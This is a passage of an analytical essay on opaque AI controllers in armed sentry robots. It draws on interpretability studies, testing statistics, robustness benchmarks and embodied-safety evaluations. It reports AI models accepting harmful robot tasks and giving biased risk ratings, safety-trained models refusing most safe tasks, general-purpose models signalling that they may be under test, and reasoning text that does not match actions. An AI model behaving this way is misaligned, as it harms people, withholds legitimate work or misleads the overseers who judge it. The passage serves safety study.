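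In simulation, with the open-source model OpenVLA, the "fast" groups of neurons produced movements about 28% larger on average than the "slow" groups. On a physical arm that carried toys, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest planned movements, while the "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. Random neurons also had little effect, which is decent evidence that the labels were meaningful. But speed and height are simple properties, and the researchers warn that one group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

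Grant and colleagues made a much bigger change by recording π0.5's activations during one task, then inserting them into the part of the network that generates movement while the robot had a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. Two of the other models did so only 52% and 57% of the time. On a physical arm, the researchers also moved the original object by 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper there, either on the wrong block or on nothing.

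The pasted activations encoded a place, although anyone who had watched only the original task would have labelled them "pick up the block". The experiment shows how easily people can mislabel what they find inside a network. If every raider in the sentry's training data came through the same gap in the fence, a pattern that engineers label "aim at the intruder" might instead mean "aim at the gap". Without the pasting, the robot arm in the experiment went to the moved object, so the result doesn't show that the robot normally ignores its cameras.

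### Sparse autoencoders

A network often keeps track of more things than a layer has neurons, so one neuron may take part in representing several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo it by rewriting each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions $u_i$ from a long list:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(h)\, u_i .$$

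Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(h).$$

The first term penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the $\alpha_i$ end up at zero. With luck, each direction, or feature, then corresponds to one thing that a person can name.

People can be too generous when naming features, so Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They kept a feature's name only if, on attempts not used to choose it, the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. On OpenVLA, features passed this test even on a task that was new to the autoencoder. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, when they forced the named feature to stay on, the arm moved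 in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% beforehand.

Artificially activating π0.5's feature for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the feature is still correctly named and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. Even so, an engineer who turned up a feature called "hold fire" without testing it first might make an armed robot shoot.

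The same features can serve as an alarm for failures. In simulation with π0.5, the alarm caught 99% of failures and went off falsely in 3% of successful attempts. Explaining the failures was much harder. A language model turned the record of active features into a short note on what had gone wrong. The notes named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and, on a physical robot, in 3 of the 8 failures that the researchers could score.

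An autoencoder can also seem accurate while losing information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues used one to copy π0.5's activations. The copy kept over 95% of their variation, but when the robot ran on it, its success rate fell from about 90% to 3%. They had averaged over the steps of each planned movement, which blurred the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. Switching a feature off is also an unreliable way to test whether the robot uses it. Doing so had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because the network stores the same concept in several features.

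The concepts a weapon needs would also be harder to label. Ahmed and colleagues could take their labels from a simulator, which has the exact position of the bowl. A simulator can't determine whether a man at a fence is surrendering, so people would have to label the footage by hand, and they would sometimes disagree.

### Readable neurons in language models

Recent research on language models suggests that superposition may be less of an obstacle than many researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. They then used gradients to trace which neurons lead to a given output.

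This should help somewhat with robots, since vision-language-action models start out as models of language and images, and Häon and colleagues found about as many readable neurons after robot training as before it. However, none of OpenVLA's neurons passed Ahmed and colleagues' naming test. Häon's team interpreted a neuron by the words it promotes, while Ahmed's team required it to be active at the right physical moments. A neuron that promotes the word "slow" could fail Ahmed's test by also being active when the arm moves fast.

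Some of the advantages of language models don't carry over to robots. Researchers can check a chatbot's neuron against vast amounts of text that anyone can read, but labelled examples of robot movement are scarce. In π0.5, a separate part of the network generates the movements, and its neurons can't be translated directly into words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds that a robot can succeed at its tasks without learning concepts that generalise, in which case there may be no clear concept to find. Even if every neuron served one function, the whole network could be as hard to follow as the old targeting program with several million lines.

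### Written reasoning

Some newer robot models generate a few sentences about the scene and the next move, then compute the movement from the images, the instruction and that text. A supervisor could read the text to learn why the robot acted, but only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produces the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance but may not be faithful.

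Researchers can test whether a robot's reasoning text affects its actions by rewriting the text while leaving the camera images unchanged. Trinh, Azam and colleagues did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) with DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that produces new reasoning text before every ten steps of movement. They chose ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so that only language determined the goal, and swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning text or in both. Each row below covers 600 attempts.

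| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own text | 97.3% |
| Correct | Model's own text with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Model's own text, from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Text from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The instruction is equally wrong in the last two rows, so the gain of nearly 48 points must come from the text. But the text doesn't determine the action, because the robot still did the right thing in three quarters of its attempts when only the text was wrong.

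A second test of DeepThinkVLA, in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026), was more discouraging. Another model corrected DeepThinkVLA's text as it was produced. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, but the robot's success rate over 1,509 attempts stayed at about 78%. When the uncorrected text announced a grasp or a release, the gripper moved accordingly 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Some of the cases without movement are harmless, since the text may announce a grasp while the arm is still on its way, but the opposite movements are harder to explain. In a separate comparison, the robot succeeded in 86 of 100 attempts with its own text and in 90 with gibberish.

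These results conflict less than they seem to. In an earlier run over four sets of tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that swapping names in the text lowered performance by 19 points in the set where only language specified the goal, but by only 3 to 6 points in the other three. The average is about 8 points, and with 100 attempts, Karnik and colleagues could not have reliably detected an effect smaller than about 10. The text seems to matter mainly when the robot can't get the goal from anywhere else.

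The evidence from driving models is similarly mixed. In one scene, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight on. When Karnik and colleagues substituted text about the arrow, the planned path slowed to a stop. On 300 difficult simulated drives, correcting the text reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of the text in the same model and three others, and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The path changed much less than when they blanked the cameras. A small change in path can prevent a crash, so both findings may be right.

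*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports a stronger effect: decisions followed the text even when it was plausible but wrong. Text can therefore influence a decision without describing the scene accurately. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) finds that text about what would happen if things were different mainly changes which actions a driving model favours, without tying them more closely to what is visible. A model that explains well may also drive badly. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no correlation across models between correct answers about cause and effect in a traffic scene and correct paths when the scene changed.

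Training can make a model's text match its actions more closely. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model when the steps in its text fitted the scene, one another and the planned path, and the share of fully consistent cases rose from 27.7% to 61.4%. They point out that a model could still compute its action in some other way and produce consistent text alongside it. The improvement also held up poorly when they edited fires, falling cyclists and other hazards into 66 scenes. The retrained model both described the hazard and responded to it properly in only 7.6% of cases. A model without this training produced text about slowing down but a path that sped up.

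### What engineers could learn about the sentry

On this evidence, engineers with full access to the network and months to study it can read parts of it, so the first premise is too strong if it covers them. The premise still holds for the officer at the depot and the supervisor at the screen, and even the engineers could not give a complete account of the network's reasoning.

Before the robot goes into service, engineers could edit thermal images so that the same man holds a rifle, a hoe or nothing, and measure the signal to fire each time. They could also fit probes for raised hands, find the features that respond to raised hands, and force those features on to check that the robot does not fire. These tests might well produce the warning about farm tools that the manual needs. If no probe could find raised hands in any layer, that would be a good reason to reject the robot.

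However, the engineers would find only what they thought of looking for. If the network also responded to the reflective strips on a jacket, they might never discover it. They also couldn't promise that a feature indicating a rifle on a clear night would indicate the same thing in fog.

A supervisor has less information in the seconds before a shot. An alarm like the one Ahmed and colleagues built could run during a patrol, but in simulation with π0.5 theirs typically went off ten steps after the failure began, which may be too late if the failure is a shot. If the controller produced text, the supervisor might read "man with a farm tool, hold fire" just as the gun fired. A hand-written lock could block the trigger whenever the text and the signal to fire disagreed. This would prevent some mistakes, but not those in which the text is also wrong.

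Investigators have a narrower question and more time. They could replay the shot from good logs if those included any random numbers the controller used, since models like π0.5 start each planned movement from random noise. They could then edit the hoe out of the farmer's hands and see whether the robot still fires. If it doesn't, the hoe made the difference on that occasion, which is a far better answer than "the network malfunctioned". They still would not know how the robot would treat the next person with a hoe, or what in the training data had caused the mistake. If the log contained the sentence "armed intruder raising a weapon", they should not accept it as the reason for the shot until they had replayed the scene with different text.

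## Whether testing can replace understanding

An army that cannot find out why its sentry robot fires can still measure how often the robot fires wrongly, and if that rate is low enough, perhaps nobody needs the explanation. This is the strongest objection to the case against opaque weapons, because it accepts the first premise and denies the second, that testing does not fully make up for opacity. The objection's best-known version comes from medicine.

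### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations from AI. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium steadies a patient's mood. Doctors have often done harm by trusting a plausible explanation over evidence. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic model because its doctors can follow it, some patients will suffer from diseases that the better model would have caught.

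This applies quite well to the sentry. An army would have the same prejudice if it preferred the older design, which shoots any farmer who wanders in, just because soldiers can understand its rule.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a more accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors have to interpret its outputs and act on them, so a slightly less accurate model that they understand may lead to better treatment. This reply is weaker for a robot that fires by itself, since nobody interprets the output before the shot. But people in medicine also worry about AI that acts without a doctor interpreting its output. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) finds the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not those against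 all medical AI that lacks explanations.

A better reply is that armies can't test robots the way London wants hospitals to test models. London wants hospitals to use a model only for the specific tasks it has been validated for, to compare it with current practice in trials on real patients, and to keep checking its accuracy afterwards. Hospitals can do this because patients' bodies respond to a drug next year much as they do this year, and patients don't try to make the drug fail. An army can't run a controlled trial against a real enemy, and the enemy will change its behaviour once it has seen the robot.

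### Soldiers, dogs and their handlers

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Nathan Gabriel Wood, 2024) makes a similar case about weapons. Holland Michel had pointed out that nobody can predict what an autonomous drone will do in a network of unknown tunnels. Wood answers that this is equally true of a soldier, and even of a fully deterministic program, because nobody knows what any of them will find there. Wood argues that users need to know how the system will respond to a given situation. Explanations, on this view, don't help during an unsupervised mission, and a list made beforehand of everything that might influence the machine would be too long to use.

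Wood models trust without explanation on a handler's trust in a combat assault dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind, but after long training together knows when it will obey, when it will misbehave and when its behaviour is hard to foresee. An animal psychologist who understands dogs far better might still be worse at predicting this one. Wood's dog, Buddy, sniffs in at least six ways, which Wood can tell apart but could not describe well enough for a stranger to recognise. Wood therefore wants every opaque weapon to have a dedicated handler, who ideally trains with it from an early stage.

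This is a good account of how people come to rely on something they can't explain, but it depends on conditions that the sentry may not meet. A dog changes little from autumn to spring, whereas a contractor can replace the sentry's weights overnight and make two years of a supervisor's experience with it unreliable. A dog's handler usually stands nearby and notices the shout or sudden movement that set it off. The sentry's supervisor watches a screen some distance away, and the network may react to something in the image that no person would notice.

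Wood concedes that the analogy is imperfect and makes the generous assumptions that armies act in good faith, test thoroughly, set their weapons to hold fire when in doubt, and don't let the software keep learning in the field. Wood also cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Engineers could have explained the ship's combat system, but the crew trusted it too much and its interface was poor. The case shows that an explainable system can still lead to disaster, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

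Human soldiers can be opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues discuss a version of this argument, which points out that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A soldier who has shot a farmer may sincerely give a false account of why. But officers do not depend on knowing a soldier's exact motives. They know what surrender means to a soldier because they are human themselves, and they can change a soldier's behaviour with a sentence. A sentry told that the harvest starts tomorrow will look more carefully at a man with a long tool. Engineers can test whether a robot would make the same adjustment, and the results so far are not encouraging.

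### Could a robot kill fewer civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that future robots could behave better in war than soldiers do. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives several reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has identified the target. It feels neither fear nor anger, and it can combine information from more sensors than a person can. It also need not share people's tendency to interpret new information to fit what they already expect, which is one explanation of what went wrong on the Vincennes.

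Human soldiers set a low standard for a robot to beat. Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% would have treated every civilian as an insurgent. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought that civilians deserved dignity and respect.

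These figures are strong evidence about soldiers, but they don't show what a robot would do. Arkin lists telling fighters from civilians as an unsolved problem. Arkin (2015) also limits the claim to narrow missions, such as guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and to intense wars between states, where robots would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. Arkin would keep soldiers alongside the robots, give people a way to override them, and support a moratorium until it is clear that the technology can save lives.

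Much of the benefit doesn't require autonomy. A soldier who operates an armed robot from a bunker can also wait safely before firing, because only the robot is at risk. Arkin's design, unlike the sentry's, would translate the laws of war into formal logic and keep the robot's behaviour within "rigorously defined ethical boundaries". A learned controller has no such readable rules unless engineers add them. Arkin's argument therefore supports hand-written rules that can stop the robot from firing more than it supports letting a network decide when to fire.

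If an opaque robot killed fewer civilians than soldiers or a simpler machine would in the same place, withdrawing it would mean accepting more deaths for the sake of decisions that people can explain, which is hard to defend. The case for using the robot therefore depends largely on whether an army could know before sending it out that it would kill fewer civilians.

### What a clean record proves

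Suppose a robot has the same unknown probability $p$ of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial, since a drug may still cause a side effect that none of the patients had.

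After 3,000 trials without a failure, the army can be fairly confident that the sentry's failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure in those trials would raise that upper limit to about 0.16%. This is useful to know, and the army can learn it without understanding anything about the network. But if the robot assesses 50 people a night for a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 18 mistakes.

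The same rule gives a much looser bound for subgroups. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials involved a person who surrendered, the bound for surrendering people is 3/30, or 10%. The trials also need to be independent. If 30 volunteers each walk up to the fence 100 times in the same field, the trials may be so similar that the effective number is closer to 30 than to 3,000.

Most importantly, the bound covers only conditions like those in the trials. Let $q$ be the share of the robot's encounters that take place in conditions nobody tested, such as thick fog. Since it might fail every time in fog, the most that the record can guarantee is

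$$p_{\text{use}} \le (1-q)\times 0.001 + q.$$

If 5% of encounters happen in fog, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean trials provide no evidence of that. An engineer who knew what the network responds to might be able to argue that fog makes no difference. The main thing understanding adds to a test record is a reason to extend it to conditions outside the trials.

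Simulation makes millions of trials practical, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. Stop Killer Robots, in its statement *Box IV* (2026), doubts that simulation is a reliable way to test complex weapons. General-purpose AI models now often output statements that they may be undergoing a test, which makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to their behaviour in use.

### When most flagged people are unarmed

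Even an accurate figure from a well-designed trial can mislead a commander. Suppose the sentry flags 99% of armed people and only 2% of unarmed ones, and that 1 person in 100 who comes to the fence is armed. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are armed and the robot flags 99 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 unarmed people, which is 198. The chance that a flagged person is armed is

$$P(\text{armed}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{0.99\times 0.01}{0.99\times 0.01 + 0.02\times 0.99} = \frac{99}{99+198} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

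If the robot fires at everyone it flags, two out of three people it shoots at are unarmed, even though it has classified 98% of all the people correctly. Its manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate.

If the same robot, with the same error rates, were used on a stretch of front where half the people who approach are armed, about 98% of the people it flagged would be armed. The commander therefore needs to know how common armed people are at the fence, which no trial of the robot can establish. If the commander wanted 99% of flagged people at the depot to be armed, the robot could wrongly flag only about 1 in 9,900 unarmed people. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this standard would take nearly 30,000 independent encounters with unarmed people without a single mistake.

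The calculation is the same for a human guard or a hand-written program, so it isn't an argument against opacity itself. But it shows why a 99% accuracy rate is a poor guide to who will die. An armed person also isn't necessarily a lawful target, and might be a friendly soldier returning from patrol.

### What happens when conditions change

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the system's sensor inputs change, as when fog reaches the depot. In a label shift, the mixture of cases changes but each kind looks the same as before, as when the harvest brings more farmers. In a concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, after a ceasefire the robot must no longer shoot a man with a rifle, even though he looks the same as he did the day before.

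Researchers have measured some of these effects in vision-language-action models, mostly with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the lighting or the background. The table gives success rates for three of the models.

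| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting position | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |

Nobody could predict from the first column that moving the camera would make UniVLA almost useless, or that π0 would perform so badly with a different starting position. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but that somewhat understates the larger ones, some of which moved the camera to twice its usual distance.

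Rewording the instructions hurt performance less, apparently because the models often ignored their instructions, as Grant and colleagues also found. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. An officer who warned a robot like this about the harvest could not count on the warning to change what it did.

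When two changes happened together, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the separate results would predict, so thorough testing has to cover combinations of conditions. Even ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as fog, rain or floodlights, give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and 3,000 trials of each would be more than three million trials.

Broader training helps. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, and its overall score on the changed tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with a different starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same process generated both the test conditions and the training runs, so the improvement covers kinds of change that the engineers had already thought of.

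A larger experiment from November 2026, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. It ran seven models through 93,800 attempts with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, including blurred images, delayed commands and faulty readings of the arm's position. Success rates fell from 79% to 97% under normal conditions to between 40% and 63%. A buyer choosing between AVA-VLA and CogACT by their ordinary scores would have picked the less robust model, because AVA-VLA did slightly better without disturbances (95% against 94%) but worse with them (50% against 58%).

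Some failures were also abrupt. With mild motion blur, π0.5 kept about two thirds of its normal success rate, but with strong blur it kept only 0.5%. TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at every blur strength. An army that had tested only mild blur would not know about this difference.

Newer models handle changed conditions better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and in 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training on the variants. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that plans its movements relative to what it currently observes rather than in fixed coordinates. It succeeded in 66% of tasks with a changed starting position, compared with 46% for the best of the earlier models in Fei and colleagues' comparison. The gap between performance on standard and changed tasks will probably keep shrinking, at least for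 changes that researchers know how to measure.

These numbers come from simulated robot arms and do not predict how the sentry would behave. An arm dropping a bowl does not indicate whether a confused sentry would shoot someone or fail to fire. The numbers do show that a high score in one setting is weak evidence about another, and that two models with the same score can have very different weaknesses.

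### Recognising vehicles and mines

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested target recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. Modern networks identify about 99% of them correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on the results. It identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. The network could therefore identify most of the vehicles from the background alone, as in the possibly apocryphal story of a network that recognised tanks by the weather.

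Shaya then used a newer image set with 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on images of two simple landscapes scored 96.8% on new images of the same landscapes but 22.8% on images of three more cluttered ones. When Shaya hid the background, the score in the unfamiliar landscapes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the network's errors. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images extracted even more information from the background and did no better in the new landscapes.

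Accuracy also depended on the radar's angle, averaging 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. The network did especially badly on vehicle types without training images at the test angle if most other types had them. In one comparison, its accuracy on those types was 9.0%, against 22.4% when no type had such images. It mostly mistook them for the types it had learned at that angle. If an army had many images of enemy tanks but few of local lorries, its network might similarly mistake the lorries for tanks.

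Demining researchers have found smaller drops in performance. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of software that looks for replica landmines on the ground, all trained on images from Italy. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, the best version reached 0.908 on images from Italy, and a different version did best on images from the United States, with 0.799. The paper also cites an earlier detector whose accuracy fell from 99.3% to 71.5% when it was tested on completely new images.

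Part of the apparent failure abroad came from a mistake in the test. The original American labels swapped the two types of mine, and correcting this raised the average score of one family of detectors there by about 25 points. A bad test can therefore make a system seem either better or worse than it is.

Repeated testing can even cause failures. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that engineers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe. If the engineers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in tropical conditions, although its training data included them.

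### Opponents who look for weaknesses

An enemy, unlike fog, will deliberately try to fool the robot sentry. If the sentry fails in only one situation in 10,000, testers running random trials will probably miss that situation for a long time. An enemy who finds it can recreate it every night, and the average failure rate is then a poor predictor of how often the sentry fails at the fence. The enemy might carry a rifle in a way that hides its outline, or provoke the sentry into shooting civilians to discredit the army that uses it.

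*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) suggests how testing for such attacks can mislead. It tested vision models against printed patterns designed to make them fail. In familiar scenes, one small model, InternVL3-2B, failed 57.7% of the time, almost always by missing the object. In street scenes that the patterns were not designed for, it failed only 35.4% of the time, but usually by putting the object in the wrong place or mistaking it for something else. The rest of a robot's software cannot detect such errors. The lower failure rate could be worse for a sentry robot, because missing a raider lets someone through the fence, whereas mistaking a hoe for a rifle may kill a farmer. Conventional object detectors changed much less between settings and still mostly failed by missing objects.

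### Where a record is enough

The second premise is too strong as a general claim. Testing can make up for opacity when the task is narrow, the surroundings are stable, and the trials cover nearly every situation the weapon will face. The navy's missile classifier on the open sea is a good example, as long as the navy keeps testing it against new missiles and decoys. Wood makes the same point about software that flies fighter jets in close combat, because although the software is probably opaque, there are few civilians around for it to mistake for the enemy.

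Some weapons with learned software fall in between. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency, using a network trained on more than 800,000 image frames, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Its limited role makes it much easier to test than a sentry. But the number of frames describes only the training data. A buyer would still need to know how often and where the missile locks on to the wrong thing.

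The premise holds for weapons that face people in open, changing surroundings, such as the sentry at the depot, and especially where an enemy can study them. The sentry's unit can't test every combination of weather, clothing, tools and behaviour, and the mix of people at the fence changes with the season and the war. The army there needs to know something about what the network responds to before it can apply the trial results to the next person at the fence.

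Alternatively, the army can make the site more like the conditions in which the robot was tested. It could move the farmers' path, light the fence, and allow the robot to fire only on clear nights when nobody else has a reason to be there. Each restriction makes the trials better evidence of how the robot will behave at the site, but leaves fewer situations in which the robot is more useful than a locked gate and a guard.

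## What a body and a weapon add to the danger

The third premise is that a body and a weapon turn a controller's errors into deaths before anyone can correct them. A chatbot's user can usually check a wrong answer, ignore it or ask again, but if the sentry's controller mistakes a hoe for a rifle, a farmer may be dead half a second later. The sentry has both a body and a gun. Most robots have only a body, and they are dangerous enough to show how much of the problem comes from the body alone.

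### What changes when software controls a body

Researchers can run a simulated robot arm through thousands of attempts because the program resets the scene after every failure. If a real robot knocks a pan of hot oil off a stove, the robot and everyone in the kitchen have to deal with the spill.

Delay also matters more when a robot is armed. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the task, the surroundings, the machine's speed and the delay before someone steps in. Suppose the sentry's gun fires ten rounds a second and starts firing by mistake. If the video arrives half a second late, the supervisor needs two seconds to realise what is happening, and the order to stop takes another half second, the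 robot fires 30 rounds before it stops. Scharre compares such supervision to giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control".

A mobile robot can also lose its radio link. Scharre describes three ways to design for this. A fail-safe robot attacks only targets a person has already approved. A fail-dangerous robot may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a fail-deadly one may attack new targets it finds. An enemy can benefit from jamming any of these robots. Jamming can stop a fail-safe robot from engaging new targets, or cut a fail-deadly one off from its supervisor.

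### What changes when the body carries a weapon

A weapon makes a robot more lethal and lets it harm people from farther away. A household robot can hurt only people within reach of its arm, while a robot with a machine gun can kill someone more than a kilometre away. Scharre adds that a weapon that attacks people is a greater hazard to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

A weapon also removes a simple protection. Engineers can make a factory robot much safer, even without understanding its controller, by limiting how hard it can press on anything. They can't do this to the sentry, because its job includes killing people. It makes the same movement whether it shoots the right person or the wrong one. Safety then depends mostly on how the controller classifies the person in front of it, and nobody in the unit can interpret that step.

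An armed robot also has enemies who want it to fail, whereas everyone who works at a nuclear power station wants it to run safely. Enemies can break into the robot's software, feed its sensors false data, or exploit its predictable reactions, a tactic Scharre calls behavioural hacking. This creates a dilemma for commanders, because a robot they can predict is also easier for an observant enemy to predict.

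Opacity does not solve that dilemma, because an enemy can find a network's weaknesses by trial and error. Scharre cites a 2015 study of networks that were generally good at recognising objects. They classified images resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other things, with more than 99.6% confidence. Human soldiers would not make this mistake, so a commander might not think to guard against it.

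### Chatbots that accept harmful tasks

Experiments on robots without weapons give some idea of how well current software handles physical danger. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested whether chatbots would approve harmful tasks for a robot. Each chatbot was told that it controlled a robot with mechanical arms and would receive accurate descriptions of what the robot's cameras saw. It then had to rate tasks as acceptable or unacceptable and judge how difficult they were. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as blackmail and theft, alongside ordinary ones such as making coffee.

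HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four chatbots accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, although the prompt did not mention permission. They all rejected a task that contained the words "sexual predation", but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. The chatbots seem to have responded partly to whether the prompt named the wrong, and not only to what the robot would do.

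In a separate test, the researchers asked two models to complete a sentence in which a security patrol officer judges how risky a person is. Mistral 7B gave "high" a probability of about 40% on average, but at least 50% if the person was Arab, Black, Muslim, Jewish or deaf. GPT-3.5 gave "high" a probability of about 50% for an Iraqi, but almost never chose it for anyone else. A sentry's controller could learn a similar association from footage in which most of the raiders belonged to one ethnic group or wore one kind of clothing.

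A Carnegie Mellon University news release (Lindahl, 2025) slightly overstated the finding when it said that robots powered by popular AI models were unsafe for general use. No robot moved in the experiment, each chatbot rated the tasks only once for each version of the prompt, and the chatbots were the ones available in December 2023. The researchers applied a strict standard from aviation, under which a system is considered unsafe after one dangerous failure until someone finds and fixes the cause. The four chatbots were unsafe by that standard, but the experiment didn't measure how often a robot would do harm.

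The leading commercial models now rarely accept harmful goals, but many openly available ones still do. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks, each showing a robot at work in a single computer-generated image or a sequence of them. The model had to choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also choose to repair a failure itself or hand over to a human. To count as fully correct, an answer had to make the right choice, identify the danger and propose a workable next step. The table gives results for the sequences.

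| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead with a harmful goal | Held back on a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.6% | 78.5% | 10.5% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |

The two models at the bottom are small enough to run on a robot's own computer, which matters if an enemy can jam the link to a larger model. Training improved the small models but also made them overly cautious. After training on 40,000 safety examples, a slightly larger Qwen model no longer went ahead with any harmful goal in the sequences, but it held back on 71.9% of the safe tasks, and the share of repairable failures it handed to a human rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

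Recognising a danger was also easier than dealing with it. In sequences that called for precautions, when GPT-6 Astra identified the risk and chose the right type of response, the response it proposed was inadequate 27.1% of the time. A robot could therefore correctly report a civilian behind its target and still choose a line of fire that endangers the civilian.

### Robot arms near human hands

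Those two studies tested judgement, not movement. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models that moved a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained the models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, then ended each trial at the first breach of a safety rule. The best model overall, π0.5, completed between 35% and 89% of trials without a breach, depending on the type of task and its difficulty.

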